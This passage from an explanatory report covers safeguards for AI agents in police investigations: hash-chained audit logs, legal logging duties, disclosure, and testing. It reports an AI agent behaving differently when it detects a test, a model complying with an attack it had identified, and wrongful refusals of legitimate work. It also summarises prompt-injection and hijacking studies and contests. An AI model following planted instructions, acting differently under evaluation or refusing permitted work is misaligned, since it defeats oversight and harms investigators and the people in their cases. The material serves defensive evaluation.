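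The policy check is easier to rerun because it is ordinary software. It should reach the same decision when given the same rules, tool call and case record, so the log needs to identify the version of the rules and preserve the case details the check used.

The model's written reasoning is worth keeping, but it may not explain why the model acted as it did. In one of the forensic experiments described earlier, the model identified a possible attack in its reasoning but complied with it anyway.

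The force can keep logs smaller by storing each piece of text once and having later entries refer to it. A model's input at each step includes the text from earlier steps, so saving the full input every time would store the same text repeatedly. If each of 100 steps adds 2,000 words, saving the full inputs would store about 10 million words (2,000 × 5,050), while saving only the new text would store 200,000.

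### Detecting changes with a hash chain

Keeping the log out of the agent's reach does not stop an administrator from editing it. A hash chain can reveal such a change. The software calculates each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry(i))

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. The table shows three entries with invented hashes, shortened to four characters. Suppose someone later edits entry 2 to replace the former partner's plate with the grey van's.

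| Entry | Original text | Original hash | Recalculated after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:01, search near first address, 417 reads | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:02, search for former partner's plate, refused | b904 | 2fd8 |
| 3 | 10:03, search near second address, 417 reads | e35a | 91c7 |

An auditor who recalculates the chain finds that the second hash no longer matches the stored one. The third doesn't match either, even though nobody changed the third entry, because its calculation includes the second hash.

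As with the hash of the phone's extraction file, this works only if the administrator cannot change the original hashes. Otherwise he could change an entry and then recalculate the whole chain. He could also delete the last few entries, since a shorter chain is still consistent. The force should therefore send the latest hash to an outside body, such as the prosecutor's office, every ten minutes. Once the prosecutor has "e35a", the administrator would need to find a false log that produces the same hash, which nobody knows how to do with full-length SHA-256 hashes. He could still change entries made since the last hash was sent.

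The chain only shows that something has changed. Recovering the original text requires a separate copy of the log. The chain also cannot show that an entry was false when the software wrote it, or that an event was never logged.

An auditor needs a second record to find events missing from the agent's log. If the plate database recorded four searches from the agent and the agent's log has three, one is missing from the log. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend several independent monitoring systems for such cross-checks. The policy check can also write a log entry before it passes on a call, and block the call if the log is unavailable. Neither measure would detect an officer who runs searches on the plate reader's own website, unless the auditor also examines that site's log.

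### The legal duties to keep logs

Article 25 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive requires logs of at least six operations on personal data: collection, alteration, consultation, disclosure, combination and erasure. Logs of consultation and disclosure must make it possible to establish the justification, date and time of each operation and, as far as possible, who consulted or disclosed the data and who received it.

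The UK copied this duty into section 62 of the Data Protection Act 2018 (*Law enforcement processing*). Section 82 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (*Data protection and privacy*) deletes the words "justification for, and" from that section. The change took effect in August 2025, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Enhanced DUAA implementation tracker*. The ICO's *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025) confirms that police no longer need to log why they accessed or disclosed personal information. They still have to log who did it and when.

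The government had two main reasons for removing the justification requirement. The Home Office's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Data Protection Act 2018 (Transitional Provision) Regulations 2023* (2023) described it as the hardest requirement to automate and said misconduct investigators rarely used it. The *Data (Use and Access) Bill factsheet* estimated that removing it would save up to 1.5 million hours of police time a year. PublicTechnology's *More standards for NHS and fewer requirements for police officers* (2024) also quotes the government as saying that people misusing data are "highly unlikely" to enter an honest reason. The cases of the officers accused in Milwaukee and Shively support that point.

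The argument about time is much weaker for an agent, because the detective has already chosen a case and a purpose and the software can copy both into every entry without any typing. The recorded purpose might still be false, but an auditor could compare it with the case file. A UK force should keep the field even though section 62 no longer requires it, and a vendor that also sells to EU police will need it anyway.

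Combination is the hardest operation to log for an agent. The ICO's *What is logging?* describes it as collating information or consolidating files. An agent may combine records whenever it writes a summary that puts the van keeper's address beside the van's movements. This happens in the model's text, without a tool call, so a log of tool calls alone would miss it. The force should therefore save each summary with a list of the records used in it.

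The duty can also fall on the vendor, because it covers organisations working on behalf of the police, according to the ICO's *Who must keep logs?*. A contract for a hosted agent should therefore specify who keeps the logs and how quickly the force can get them. Logs from older databases may be incomplete. The Home Office extended an exemption for some systems set up before May 2016 until 6 May 2026, partly because some could not record who had received information. A gateway in front of such a database can log the agent's requests, but not those of officers who log in directly.

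In the United States, the FBI's CJIS policy requires audit records to establish what happened, when and where it happened, its source and outcome, and the identity of the people or software involved. Agencies must protect the logs, review them weekly and keep them for at least a year. A single burglary agent limited to 300 searches a day could make 2,100 between weekly reviews, so software would have to pick out the unusual ones for a person to read.

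| | EU Article 25 | UK section 62 | FBI CJIS policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for access | Required | No longer required | Not specifically listed |
| Minimum time to keep logs | None stated | None stated | One year |
| Model version and full results | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

A force could satisfy all three sets of rules with a log that is too thin to reconstruct what its agent did.

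### What happened with AI-written police reports

The closest practical test of such records comes from report-writing software that police already use. Draft One, sold by the US company Axon, writes reports from officers' body camera audio. It isn't an AI agent because it doesn't choose its own searches, but outsiders have asked to see what it wrote.

In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, published an investigation based on police records and Axon's manuals. It describes how an officer edits a draft written by Axon's software, signs a statement that she has reviewed it, and copies the text into the department's system. The draft disappears when she closes the window. After that, only the officer's memory can show which words came from the software.

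EFF found that Axon's audit logs recorded when an officer requested a draft, signed the statement or changed the settings, but not what the software had written. Departments could not export a list of the reports the software had helped to write, and police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF they could not identify which of their reports these were. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months, because it required a disclosure in each one and could search for the words "draft one". Axon itself tracked which reports used the product, and exported the data for a Colorado department that was struggling to answer a journalist's request.

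An Axon product manager said the company discarded drafts by design to avoid creating "more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. In a statement to Ars Technica, reported in *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, Axon said its product mirrors the existing process, in which only the final report is saved and open to disclosure. It added that an officer must edit, review and approve every report.

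Departments don't usually keep every version an officer types, as Axon points out, but EFF replies that a typed report has one author, whereas Draft One adds a second. EFF campaigns against AI-written police reports, but its objection here is strong because the two authors make different mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes tests at Carnegie Mellon University in which the software's notes recorded only that an assault victim was not taken to a medical facility, but the report stated that she had refused to go. In a separate exercise, experienced officers missed many errors planted in reports, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. The officers had no training in editing AI text, and the setting was artificial. But if such an error reached court, only the saved draft could show whether the software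 or the officer had introduced it.

California has since required departments to keep that draft. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 524 on 10 October 2025, and Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* calls it the first state law to require disclosure of AI in police reports. According to *SB 524 — Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025), a summary by the law firm LCW, each page must name the program and state that AI wrote all or part of the report. A press release from the state senator who wrote the bill says departments must keep the first draft for as long as the final report. They must also record who created the report and which video or audio it relied on. The bill also limits how vendors may use the information that police send them, according to its digest, reproduced by CalMatters.

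The law would cover only part of the burglary agent's work. An analysis for the California Legislature defines the first draft as the initial document or narrative that AI produces alone. If the agent revised its report five times before showing it to the detective, the department would presumably have to keep the first version, although she never saw it. The summaries of the law mention no duty to keep the plate searches behind the report, where the mistake could have begun.

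### Disclosure to the defence

Under the Supreme Court's 1963 decision in *Brady v. Maryland*, American prosecutors have a constitutional duty to disclose evidence that is favourable to the defendant and material to guilt or punishment. In England and Wales, the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 requires prosecutors to disclose material that might reasonably be considered capable of undermining their case or helping the defence. An AI agent's log can easily contain such material, although neither rule was written for AI agents.

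Suppose prosecutors charge the grey van's keeper. The log might show that the agent found two other vehicles near two of the burglaries, as could easily happen by chance, but pursued only the van. The defence would want to know why, and the final report might not mention the other vehicles. A search that found no trace of the van near the third address could also help the keeper.

The defence would need the log entries for the case, the saved results, the versions of the model and rules, and the copied hashes. A readable timeline would help a lawyer who has no time to study thousands of entries, if each line links to the original record.

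Some of this material would expose other people. The three plate searches returned about 1,250 reads, nearly all of them plates of drivers who had nothing to do with the burglaries. The prosecution could replace each of these drivers' plates with its own code, used every time that plate appears, so that the defence can still look for repeated sightings. However, the edited file would no longer match its hash. The court could let an independent expert check the original, or the software could hash each read separately so that the unedited reads can still be checked.

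Lawyers can still argue about drafts under the California law. According to another California Legislature analysis, AI drafts do not count as an officer's official statement. If the draft described a blue van and the signed report a grey one, a defence lawyer could not present the draft's description as the officer's official account, but she could still ask why the colour changed.

Prosecutors in King County, which includes Seattle, respond to these problems by refusing police narratives written with AI. Their memo, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, describes an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who was not at the scene. An officer who certifies such a report could face questions about it whenever she testifies.

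### The log as another sensitive database

A log detailed enough for the defence to use also shows whom police suspect, where those people have been and which witnesses have talked. It can keep records after they have been deleted from the source databases. If the agent's log kept every result after the county deleted its plate reads, 500 burglary cases a year would leave 625,000 reads in the log that should also have been deleted.

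A force can store the entries apart from the results and keep them for different lengths of time. The ICO's *How long can we keep logs for?* says UK law sets no fixed period. It tells organisations to keep logs only as long as necessary, while allowing for internal investigations and criminal proceedings. One possible arrangement would be:

| Material | Period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Entries without full results | Several years | Misuse may appear only as a pattern across many cases |
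| Results in a prosecuted case | Until appeals end | The defence may need to check them |
| Results in a case without charges | One year, then a review | The case may reopen, or someone wrongly stopped may complain |

The hash chain can still be verified after these deletions if each entry contains the hash of its results file instead of the results. But someone can sometimes work out the original data from its hash. A current British number plate has about 1.2 billion possible combinations of letters and digits, and an ordinary computer could hash them all in minutes to find the match. The software should therefore add a long random value to the results before hashing them, store that value with the results, and delete both together.

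Access to the log should also be limited. Otherwise, an officer whose plate search was blocked by the policy check could look for the same car in a colleague's results saved in the log. The ICO's *What are the security considerations for logging?* advises giving only selected people access to full logs. In its example, an ordinary user can see who last opened a file and when, while an internal investigator can also see the device and location. Whenever someone reads the agent's full log, the system should record it in a log that somebody else reviews.

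UK and EU law also allow police to use these logs only to check that processing was lawful, monitor themselves, protect the data or support criminal proceedings. A detective's search of the past year's logs for every car that had interested a colleague would be hard to justify on any of these grounds. The policy check should also keep the agent out of old logs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend holding any request to delete log records until a person has reviewed it.

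## How the controls are tested

A police force that bars its agent from reading old logs still has to test whether the software enforces the rule. It can send a forbidden request and check that the system refuses it. That test does not measure how often the model would try to read the logs, which matters because an attempt could get through if the rule is wrong. The force therefore has to test the software's permissions and the model's behaviour separately.

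### Permission tests and behaviour tests

A permission test checks whether the software refuses forbidden tool calls and allows proper ones. The tester sends calls directly to the policy check, bypassing the model. The policy check should return the same result for the same call every time, so one run of each test is usually enough. Timing faults are an exception because they may appear only when the tester sends many calls at once. For example, two sub-agents might both spend the same part of a case budget.

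In a behaviour test, testers give the whole agent a task and record what the model tries to do. The model may act differently each time, so they need many runs with varied wording, evidence and planted text. They should record a forbidden call even if the policy check stops it, because if an agent asks for informants' files in one run out of ten, the force is relying heavily on that one check.

For the burglary agent, four roles, five tools and three case statuses (open, closed and reassigned) give 60 combinations, which software can test in minutes. A small part of the test matrix might look like this:

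| Who is asking | Tool call | Case status | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective on the case | Read the second burglary report | Open | Allow |
| Detective on the case | Open a sealed juvenile record | Open | Refuse |
| Detective who has just left the case | Search plates near the second address | Reassigned | Refuse |
| Detective who worked on the case | Search the seized phone | Closed | Refuse |
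| Administrator | Read a witness statement | Open | Refuse |
| Sub-agent comparing plate reads | Search the seized phone | Open | Refuse |
| Detective on the case | Send a patrol alert with one approval | Open | Hold for the supervisor |

The matrix needs some calls that should succeed. Otherwise, a broken policy check that refused everything would pass.

To test whether an officer who has left the case still has access, the tester should start a session as that officer, make a search that succeeds, record the transfer, and then repeat the search with the same unexpired token. Starting a new session after the transfer would not show whether the system was still relying on a stored permission.

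The tester should request the sealed record by number, by the juvenile's name and through a search that covers the whole case. The refusal should not reveal whose record it is. The tester should also check the database's own log, because the software might fetch the record before displaying a refusal.

### Three measures of behaviour

Behaviour tests need at least three measures:

- Attack success rate = attacks that achieve their goal ÷ attacks tried
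- Task completion = legitimate tasks finished correctly ÷ legitimate tasks given
- Wrongful refusal rate = legitimate requests refused ÷ legitimate requests made

Invented results for five agents show why a force needs all three.

| Agent | Attack success | Task completion | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Runs out of time on most tasks | 2% | 15% | 1% |
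| Does whatever any text tells it | 60% | 95% | 0% |
| Works under badly written rules | 1% | 88% | 30% |
| Works under well-written rules | 1% | 88% | 4% |

An agent that refuses everything has the lowest attack success rate but is useless. The agent that runs out of time looks safe only because it often stops before it reaches the planted text. The last two agents differ only in wrongful refusals. Under the badly written rules, the agent still finishes most tasks by trying other routes or asking the detective for help, so the task completion rate alone would not show the extra work.

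*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 40 computing tasks, with 56 kinds of attack and 26,220 attacked runs without added defences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate, at 3.2 per cent, but a spending limit had cut its runs short, and the researchers warn against reading the figure as resistance to attack. GPT-5 finished the user's task in 94.3 per cent of attacked runs, yet 26.3 per cent of the attacks on it succeeded. A detective who received the answer she wanted would have little reason to suspect that an attack had also succeeded.

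INFUSE also reports a refusal rate, which never exceeded 1 per cent for any model, but it counts only refusals during attacks. A police force would have to measure wrongful refusals separately. The force's tests should include material that resembles an attack on the agent but isn't one, such as a message in which one suspect tells another to delete some photographs. The agent needs to report that message without obeying it or refusing to read the phone.

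Testers also have to decide what counts as a successful attack. Nguyen and colleagues used software to check for definite effects, such as a changed file, and a language model to judge the record of each run. On average, the software counted 15.4 per cent of attacks as successful and the model counted 19.6 per cent. When people checked a sample, they found that the single model judge tended to miss successful attacks, while a panel of three models closely matched their own judgements. A force could use software to detect definite events, such as an email leaving the sandbox, and have staff read a sample of the other runs.

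### What 300 clean runs can prove

Suppose the burglary agent completes 300 independent test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. Setting that chance at 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1 per cent

The 95 per cent upper bound on the true rate is roughly 3 ÷ n, where n is the number of clean runs. For 300 clean runs, the bound is about 1 per cent. If the true rate were any higher, there would have been less than a 5 per cent chance of all 300 runs being clean.

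If detectives run the agent 2,000 times a week, a 1 per cent failure rate would produce about 20 failures a week. The test result is also consistent with no failures at all. To bring the upper bound down to one failure a week, the force would need about 6,000 runs without a failure. At 99 per cent confidence instead of 95, the bound from the original 300 runs would rise to about 1.5 per cent, or 30 failures a week.

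The calculation depends on the runs being independent. If testers write ten scenarios and run each 30 times, they have 300 runs but only ten situations. If the agent's failures depend mainly on the situation, ten clean results would leave an upper bound of about 26 per cent on the failure rate. Three hundred different scenarios would be much more informative but would take much more work to write.

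The testers must also be able to detect failures. A tester who read only the agent's final summary would miss an unauthorised search that the summary left out. Medical studies can miss side effects in the same way, so *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who sees a report of "zero events" to ask how thorough the detection methods were.

Even with independent runs and good detection, the bound applies only when the model, rules and tools are the same as in the test and the mix of evidence and attacks is similar. Real attackers can look for methods the tester never tried instead of choosing at random from the tester's collection, and one who finds such a method may succeed far more than 1 per cent of the time.

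### Government tests and public competitions

In January 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, showed how much new attacks can change test results. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests in AgentDojo's simulated environments of an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. CAISI uses "hijacking" to mean getting an agent to follow planted instructions. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, then developed new attacks specifically for this model. The best of these succeeded 81 per cent of the time on tasks that had not been used during development.

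The model is now old, so these figures do not apply to current products. But the same agent produced both results, and a buyer who saw only the 11 per cent figure would have badly underestimated the risk.

CAISI also repeated attacks with five goals 25 times each, which raised the average success rate from 57 to 80 per cent. If every attempt had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, nearly every attack would have worked at least once in 25 attempts, so some attacks must have been much harder than others. CAISI recommends reporting each goal separately, since a hijacked agent that sends a harmless email does less damage than one that steals a user's files. A police force should likewise report unnecessary plate searches separately from leaked witness statements.

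Competitions bring in many more attackers. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a public contest sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. The organisers offered $171,800 in prizes for making agents break their rules in simulated settings such as healthcare and finance. Automated systems judged the entries, and experts from the UK and US government institutes could review appeals. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a later contest that Gray Swan ran with both government institutes and AI companies.

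| | 2025 contest | Later contest |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Reported success rate | 5.7% by chatting with the agent, 27.1% through planted text | 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model |

Participants in both contests successfully attacked every model. The chat attacks resemble requests from a dishonest officer, and the planted-text attacks resemble messages on a suspect's phone that contain instructions for the agent.

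The two contests' reported rates were calculated differently, so the rapid progress they appear to show may not be real. The 2025 paper divided successful attacks by user sessions, while Dziemian and colleagues divided them by attempts. Dividing by attempts gives just over 3 per cent for both contests, but that comparison is also poor because the scenarios changed and most attacks in the later contest also had to stay hidden from the user. A vendor that quotes an attack success rate should say how it was calculated.

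The later contest was in some ways easier for attackers than a police investigation would be, because participants saw the agent's previous conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A suspect would usually have to guess both. However, Dziemian and colleagues point out that even a low success rate matters when an agent reads thousands of outside items a day.

The researchers also tested whether attacks that had succeeded against one model worked on others. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on the others 44 to 81 per cent of the time. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. A vendor could therefore get a perfect score by testing a strong model only with attacks that had beaten weak ones. A force also cannot assume that the most capable model is the safest, since CAISI's *Insights into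 AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that resistance did not consistently rise with capability.

The contest now recurs, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about a model from the company Reflection, lists rounds up to August 2026. It also gives CAISI's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks from the contests now succeed less than 1 per cent of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

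Kurakin's team at Google DeepMind then tested whether a better attacker would succeed more often. They wrote 100 simulated scenarios in which AI agents worked together to find text that would make a model call an unrelated tool, usually a harmless one. With three weaker models as the attacker, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios for up to 150 attempts each. By the 3 ÷ n rule, a tester might have concluded that no more than about 3 per cent of such scenarios were vulnerable.

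When the researchers used Gemini 4 Argon itself to attack the same model as before, it succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 within the limit of 320. The researchers had switched off Google's defences outside the model, so these results describe the model alone. A police agent with a policy check could refuse many of the resulting calls.

Three models that anyone can download and install, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, did much worse, each resisting in only one of the 100 scenarios. A department that wants to run an agent on its own computers may have to use this kind of model, which makes limits outside the model especially important.

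### When the agent behaves differently in a test

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that a good result can also mislead if the agent behaves differently under evaluation. They add that existing tests can be sensitive to small changes in wording and reproduce only some of the conditions of real use.

If a test case is obviously fake, with every victim called "Test Person" and every crime happening on "Sample Street", the model may treat it as an exercise. Testers should therefore include realistic names and spelling mistakes, leave out some details, and avoid mentioning a test in the agent's instructions.

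Testers should also compare the agent's behavior in tests with its behavior in live work. Suppose it tries a forbidden search once in 1,000 test runs but once in 100 live runs. This could mean that the agent behaves better when it detects a test, or that real cases are more confusing. In either case, the test results are a poor guide to how it behaves in live work, and the force should pause the agent and find out why the rates differ before using it again.

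The policy check does not have this problem, since it applies the same rules in a test as in a live case.

### Introducing the agent in stages

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a phased introduction but do not set thresholds for moving between phases. For the burglary agent, a force might use these five stages, with figures chosen for illustration:

| Stage | Start when | Stop when |
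|---|---|---|
| Synthetic records in a sandbox | Every permission test passes, and the sandbox has no route to live systems | A forbidden call succeeds |
| Copies of closed cases | No attack succeeds in 300 varied runs, and lawyers approve the use of the data | The agent gets data from outside the copied case, or wrongful refusals exceed 5% |
| Silent running beside detectives | The agent completes 80% of its closed-case tasks correctly | It tries forbidden calls more than twice as often as in tests |
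| Read-only pilot | Reviewers find no serious mistake in 100 silent cases | A search goes outside its limits, or an entry is missing from the log |
| Limited actions | The pilot runs for three months without a stop, and staff have practised shutting the agent down | An action takes effect without approval, or contributes to a wrongful police stop |

Synthetic records let testers plant attacks without putting real people at risk. The testers also know the right answer in advance. For example, they could invent a van that passed two addresses and a delivery van that the agent should rule out.

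Closed cases add the disorder of real police work to the tests, but testers need to remove the outcome and anything recorded after the agent would have started. Otherwise, the agent could find the arrested person's name in the file. Solved burglaries also make the job look easier than it is, so the set should include unsolved ones and cases in which officers suspected the wrong person. The force still needs a lawful reason to use data from closed cases for testing.

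During silent running, the agent works on live cases but detectives do not see its results. It should receive only the records that detectives have already retrieved, because its own searches would still expose information about drivers and witnesses. Software can log any further searches the agent requests without running them. Reviewers then compare the agent's conclusions with the detectives'.

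A reviewer outside the investigation should check the silent results each day for anything urgent. If the agent finds a message that clears the van's keeper, the reviewer should pass the original message to the detective without waiting for the trial to end, and record that the case is no longer a fair comparison.

The read-only pilot is the first stage in which the agent searches live databases itself. The force could limit the pilot to five trained detectives and burglary cases. At 20 runs a week, it would take 15 weeks to reach 300 runs, so a first month without problems would prove little. Detectives should check every lead against the original record and report both false leads and leads the agent missed.

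In the final stage, the force should add one action at a time. It could start with drafts of preservation requests. Patrol alerts should come last and should still require two approvals. Even if 100 silent cases produced no serious mistakes, the true rate could still be about 3 in 100, which is too high for alerts that nobody checks.

The response to a stop should depend on the cause. If an administrator entered the wrong camera list, the force can correct the rule, repeat the permission tests and resume. If the agent followed planted text, the force should go back to testing it on synthetic records, because the same weakness could affect every case it handles.

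### Changes that require new tests

A test result applies to a particular combination of model, software, rules and data. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 attacks that had succeeded in one harness and replayed them in two others, using the same models and tasks. Only 22.4 per cent worked again. Some of the drop was probably due to chance, since Dziemian and colleagues found that successful attacks did not always work a second time even on the same model. Still, a vendor's result from one harness is weak evidence about another, and changing the harness can make an agent more or less vulnerable.

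| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Model version, prompt or harness | All permission and behaviour tests |
| New tool, database or column | All permission tests, plus tasks and attacks that could use the new access |
| Role or access rule | All permission tests, plus legitimate tasks to measure wrongful refusals |
| Network or login settings | All permission tests and every blocked connection |
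| New type of crime or evidence | Permission tests for the new cases, plus a new set of behaviour tests |
| Newly discovered attack | That attack and variations on it |

The force may not know about some of these changes. A cloud vendor could update its model overnight, leaving detectives with an agent that nobody at the force has tested. The contract should require the vendor to fix the model version, give notice of changes and keep the old version available until the force has tested the new one.

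A force should also repeat the behaviour tests every few months, even if its system hasn't changed, because attackers will have better tools. If one run takes two minutes, 300 runs take ten hours, so software could do them overnight. Staff would need time the next day to read the failures and a sample of the apparent successes.

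## What agencies and vendors have shown in practice

Before buying an agent and testing it, a department has to rely on what vendors and other agencies have published. Most of the vendors' material is marketing. US federal agencies must answer a set list of questions about the safeguards on their riskiest AI systems, but federal law-enforcement agencies have often answered late or incompletely.

### Five products

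TRULEO, which says hundreds of US agencies use its platform, offers the closest match to the burglary agent. Besides tracing linked vehicles, its agents look for "pattern of life anomalies" in plate reads, which presumably means departures from a driver's routine. Software has to work out the routine before it can spot a departure, so this feature probably needs weeks of data on people with no known connection to a crime. It could not work within a half-hour search window, and TRULEO mentions no limits on dates, places or cases in its press release.

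Penlink, whose customers include US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), launched CoAnalyst360 on 2 June 2026. According to the company's announcement, as relayed in BriefGlance's *Penlink's New AI 'Co-Analyst'* (2026), an investigator sets an objective, then several agents divide it into tasks, query multiple systems and write a report that changes as new information arrives. Penlink promises "analyst-in-the-loop workflows", but the article doesn't identify any action that requires an analyst's approval.

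Thomson Reuters' *Agentic AI in government investigations* describes agents that plan an inquiry and search court records, company registers, sanctions lists and news archives with "minimal human intervention". The article recommends human checks, but it does not mention CLEAR Investigate, the investigation product Thomson Reuters sells, so a buyer cannot assume that the product works as the article describes.

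Longeye analyses files that police upload. The Washington Post interviewed its users for an article that The Indiana Lawyer also ran, under the title *Detectives test out a potential crime-fighting partner*. Nothing in the article suggests that Longeye chooses its own searches of outside databases, so it may be closer to a workflow than an agent.

Bobbi, which runs on Salesforce software, answers non-emergency questions from the public for two British police forces. The main account of its results is a promotional article by Salesforce, *“Bobbi” Six Months On* (2026).

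| Product and type of source | Data it can reach | What it can do | Controls claimed | Evidence from outside the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRULEO's agents (vendor statement) | Plate reads, jail calls, online sources and police databases | Search, link people and vehicles, write case briefs | On-premises system, "full audit logging", cited sources | One customer's praise, in the vendor's release |
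| CoAnalyst360 (vendor statement, relayed by BriefGlance) | Several unnamed systems | Plan tasks, query systems, write reports | Analyst oversight | None in BriefGlance's account |
| Thomson Reuters agents (vendor statement about agents in general) | Court, company, sanctions and news records | Plan searches, map a person's connections, flag risks | Human checks, a record of activity | None in the article |
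| Longeye (vendor statements and press interviews) | Files that police upload to one case | Translate calls, build timelines and maps, pick out key moments | "Closed sandbox", cited sources, audit trail | Accounts from police and prison staff |
| Bobbi (vendor statement with police quotes) | 91 approved articles and what the person types | Answer questions, pass people to staff | No open internet, 350-word limit on answers | Quotes from the forces, in the vendor's article |

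None of these sources reports an attack test, a rate of wrongful refusals or an outside audit of permissions. The vendors may have unpublished results, but a buyer can't rely on tests it hasn't seen.

### What Longeye's users report

Longeye has the best evidence of the four investigative products, because named users outside the company described their experience to a reporter. Lauren Cunningham, a detective in Oklahoma City, used to spend about 20 hours a week monitoring murder suspects' jail calls and now spends less than five. A colleague used the software to translate ten calls and found a confession. Oklahoma prison staff say they learned of a planned assault from an analysis of one contraband phone and prevented it.

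These accounts come from real deployments, but they don't measure what the software misses. If a detective listens to five hours of calls instead of 20, she won't know whether the other 15 contained a threat or an alibi. A department could check by having someone listen to a random sample of the calls the software did not flag. Most cases involving Longeye are also still unresolved, so courts have had little chance to examine its results.

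Defence lawyers may not get many chances to ask for Longeye's log, because they may never learn that police used the software. Cunningham told the Post that detectives would probably not have to disclose their use of it, because it counts as "work product". Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association said existing state laws may not cover Longeye either, since it doesn't write patrol reports.

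In theory, Longeye's design has a security advantage because each case file is self-contained. If a planted message misled the model, the model could not reveal records from other cases. The company describes its "closed sandbox" mainly as a way to keep unreliable outside information out of the analysis. A department also needs to test the sandbox's network connections to confirm that a malicious file cannot send evidence out.

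### Bobbi and the benefits of a narrow job

Thames Valley Police and Hampshire & Isle of Wight Constabulary launched Bobbi in November 2025 after 12 weeks of testing and piloting. It draws its answers from 91 approved articles and cannot search the open internet. Salesforce says Bobbi handles about 200 conversations a day, completes about 45 per cent of contacts without staff, and directs the rest to other channels.

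Bobbi is a good example of least privilege because its job needs so little access. Anyone, including an attacker, can type an instruction into it, but the 91 articles do not contain, for example, a neighbour's criminal record. An attacker might get Bobbi to give bad advice, which could still hurt someone, but could not use those articles to find a witness.

Narrow access does not help if the model fails to detect danger. Salesforce describes a 16-year-old boy who could not safely phone while his father was threatening people at home. Bobbi flagged his messages, and a human operator sent officers. The company says Bobbi identifies two cases of violence against women and girls on an average day, but it does not say how many it misses. Two a day is 730 a year, and if those were 95 per cent of all such cases, Bobbi would miss about 38 a year.

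The workload figures also need explaining. At 200 conversations a day, Bobbi would handle 73,000 a year, and 45 per cent of that is nearly 33,000. Salesforce also says Bobbi manages "the equivalent of 14,000 citizen contacts annually", but doesn't define the term. It may be counting only contacts that staff would otherwise have handled. If so, its estimate that Bobbi saves 3,266 working hours a year would come to about 14 minutes per contact.

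The 91 articles limit what Bobbi uses for its answers, but they may not limit what the account that connects it to police systems can read. Salesforce says the technology underneath Bobbi "integrates directly with legacy policing systems", which avoids retyping information and lets officers' replies reach the public. A force considering a similar product should examine that account's permissions, particularly before it adds more agents. The two forces are already developing some for internal work such as human resources.

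Bobbi isn't used in investigations and can't run plate searches or read seized phones, so its record is weak evidence about how safely an investigative agent would work. The record does suggest that a police force can get useful work from an agent without giving it case files.

### The US federal rules for high-impact AI

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set rules for federal agencies' use of high-impact AI in memorandum M-25-21, issued on 3 April 2025. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety.

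OMB presumes that several law-enforcement uses fall into this category, including identifying criminal suspects, tracking private vehicles over time in public places, applying digital forensic techniques and monitoring social media. A federal version of the burglary agent would do at least three of these.

An agency cannot avoid the category just by having a person approve each decision, but it can argue in writing that the AI's output is not a principal basis for officers' actions. If a detective checked every plate read herself, the agency might describe the agent's suggestion as only a lead. That argument would be much weaker if she usually accepted the suggestion without checking, as people often did in the approval experiments.

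Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact uses:

| Practice | What the agency must do |
|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Test against expected real-world results, even without access to the vendor's code |
| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights, with a review by someone outside the development work |
| Monitoring | Look for harm and for changes in the system or its use |
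| Training | Teach operators to interpret the output and manage the risks |
| Human oversight | Assign responsibility and, where practicable, provide a fail-safe |
| Appeals | Offer affected people a timely human review where appropriate |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment where appropriate |

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to put these practices in place. They had to "safely discontinue" any use that did not comply by then. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice after finding that it would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations.

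Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in size and duration and the chief AI officer has certified them. The agency should still follow those practices where practicable and let people affected by a pilot opt out where possible. People could rarely opt out in a criminal investigation, so the limits on size and duration matter more there.

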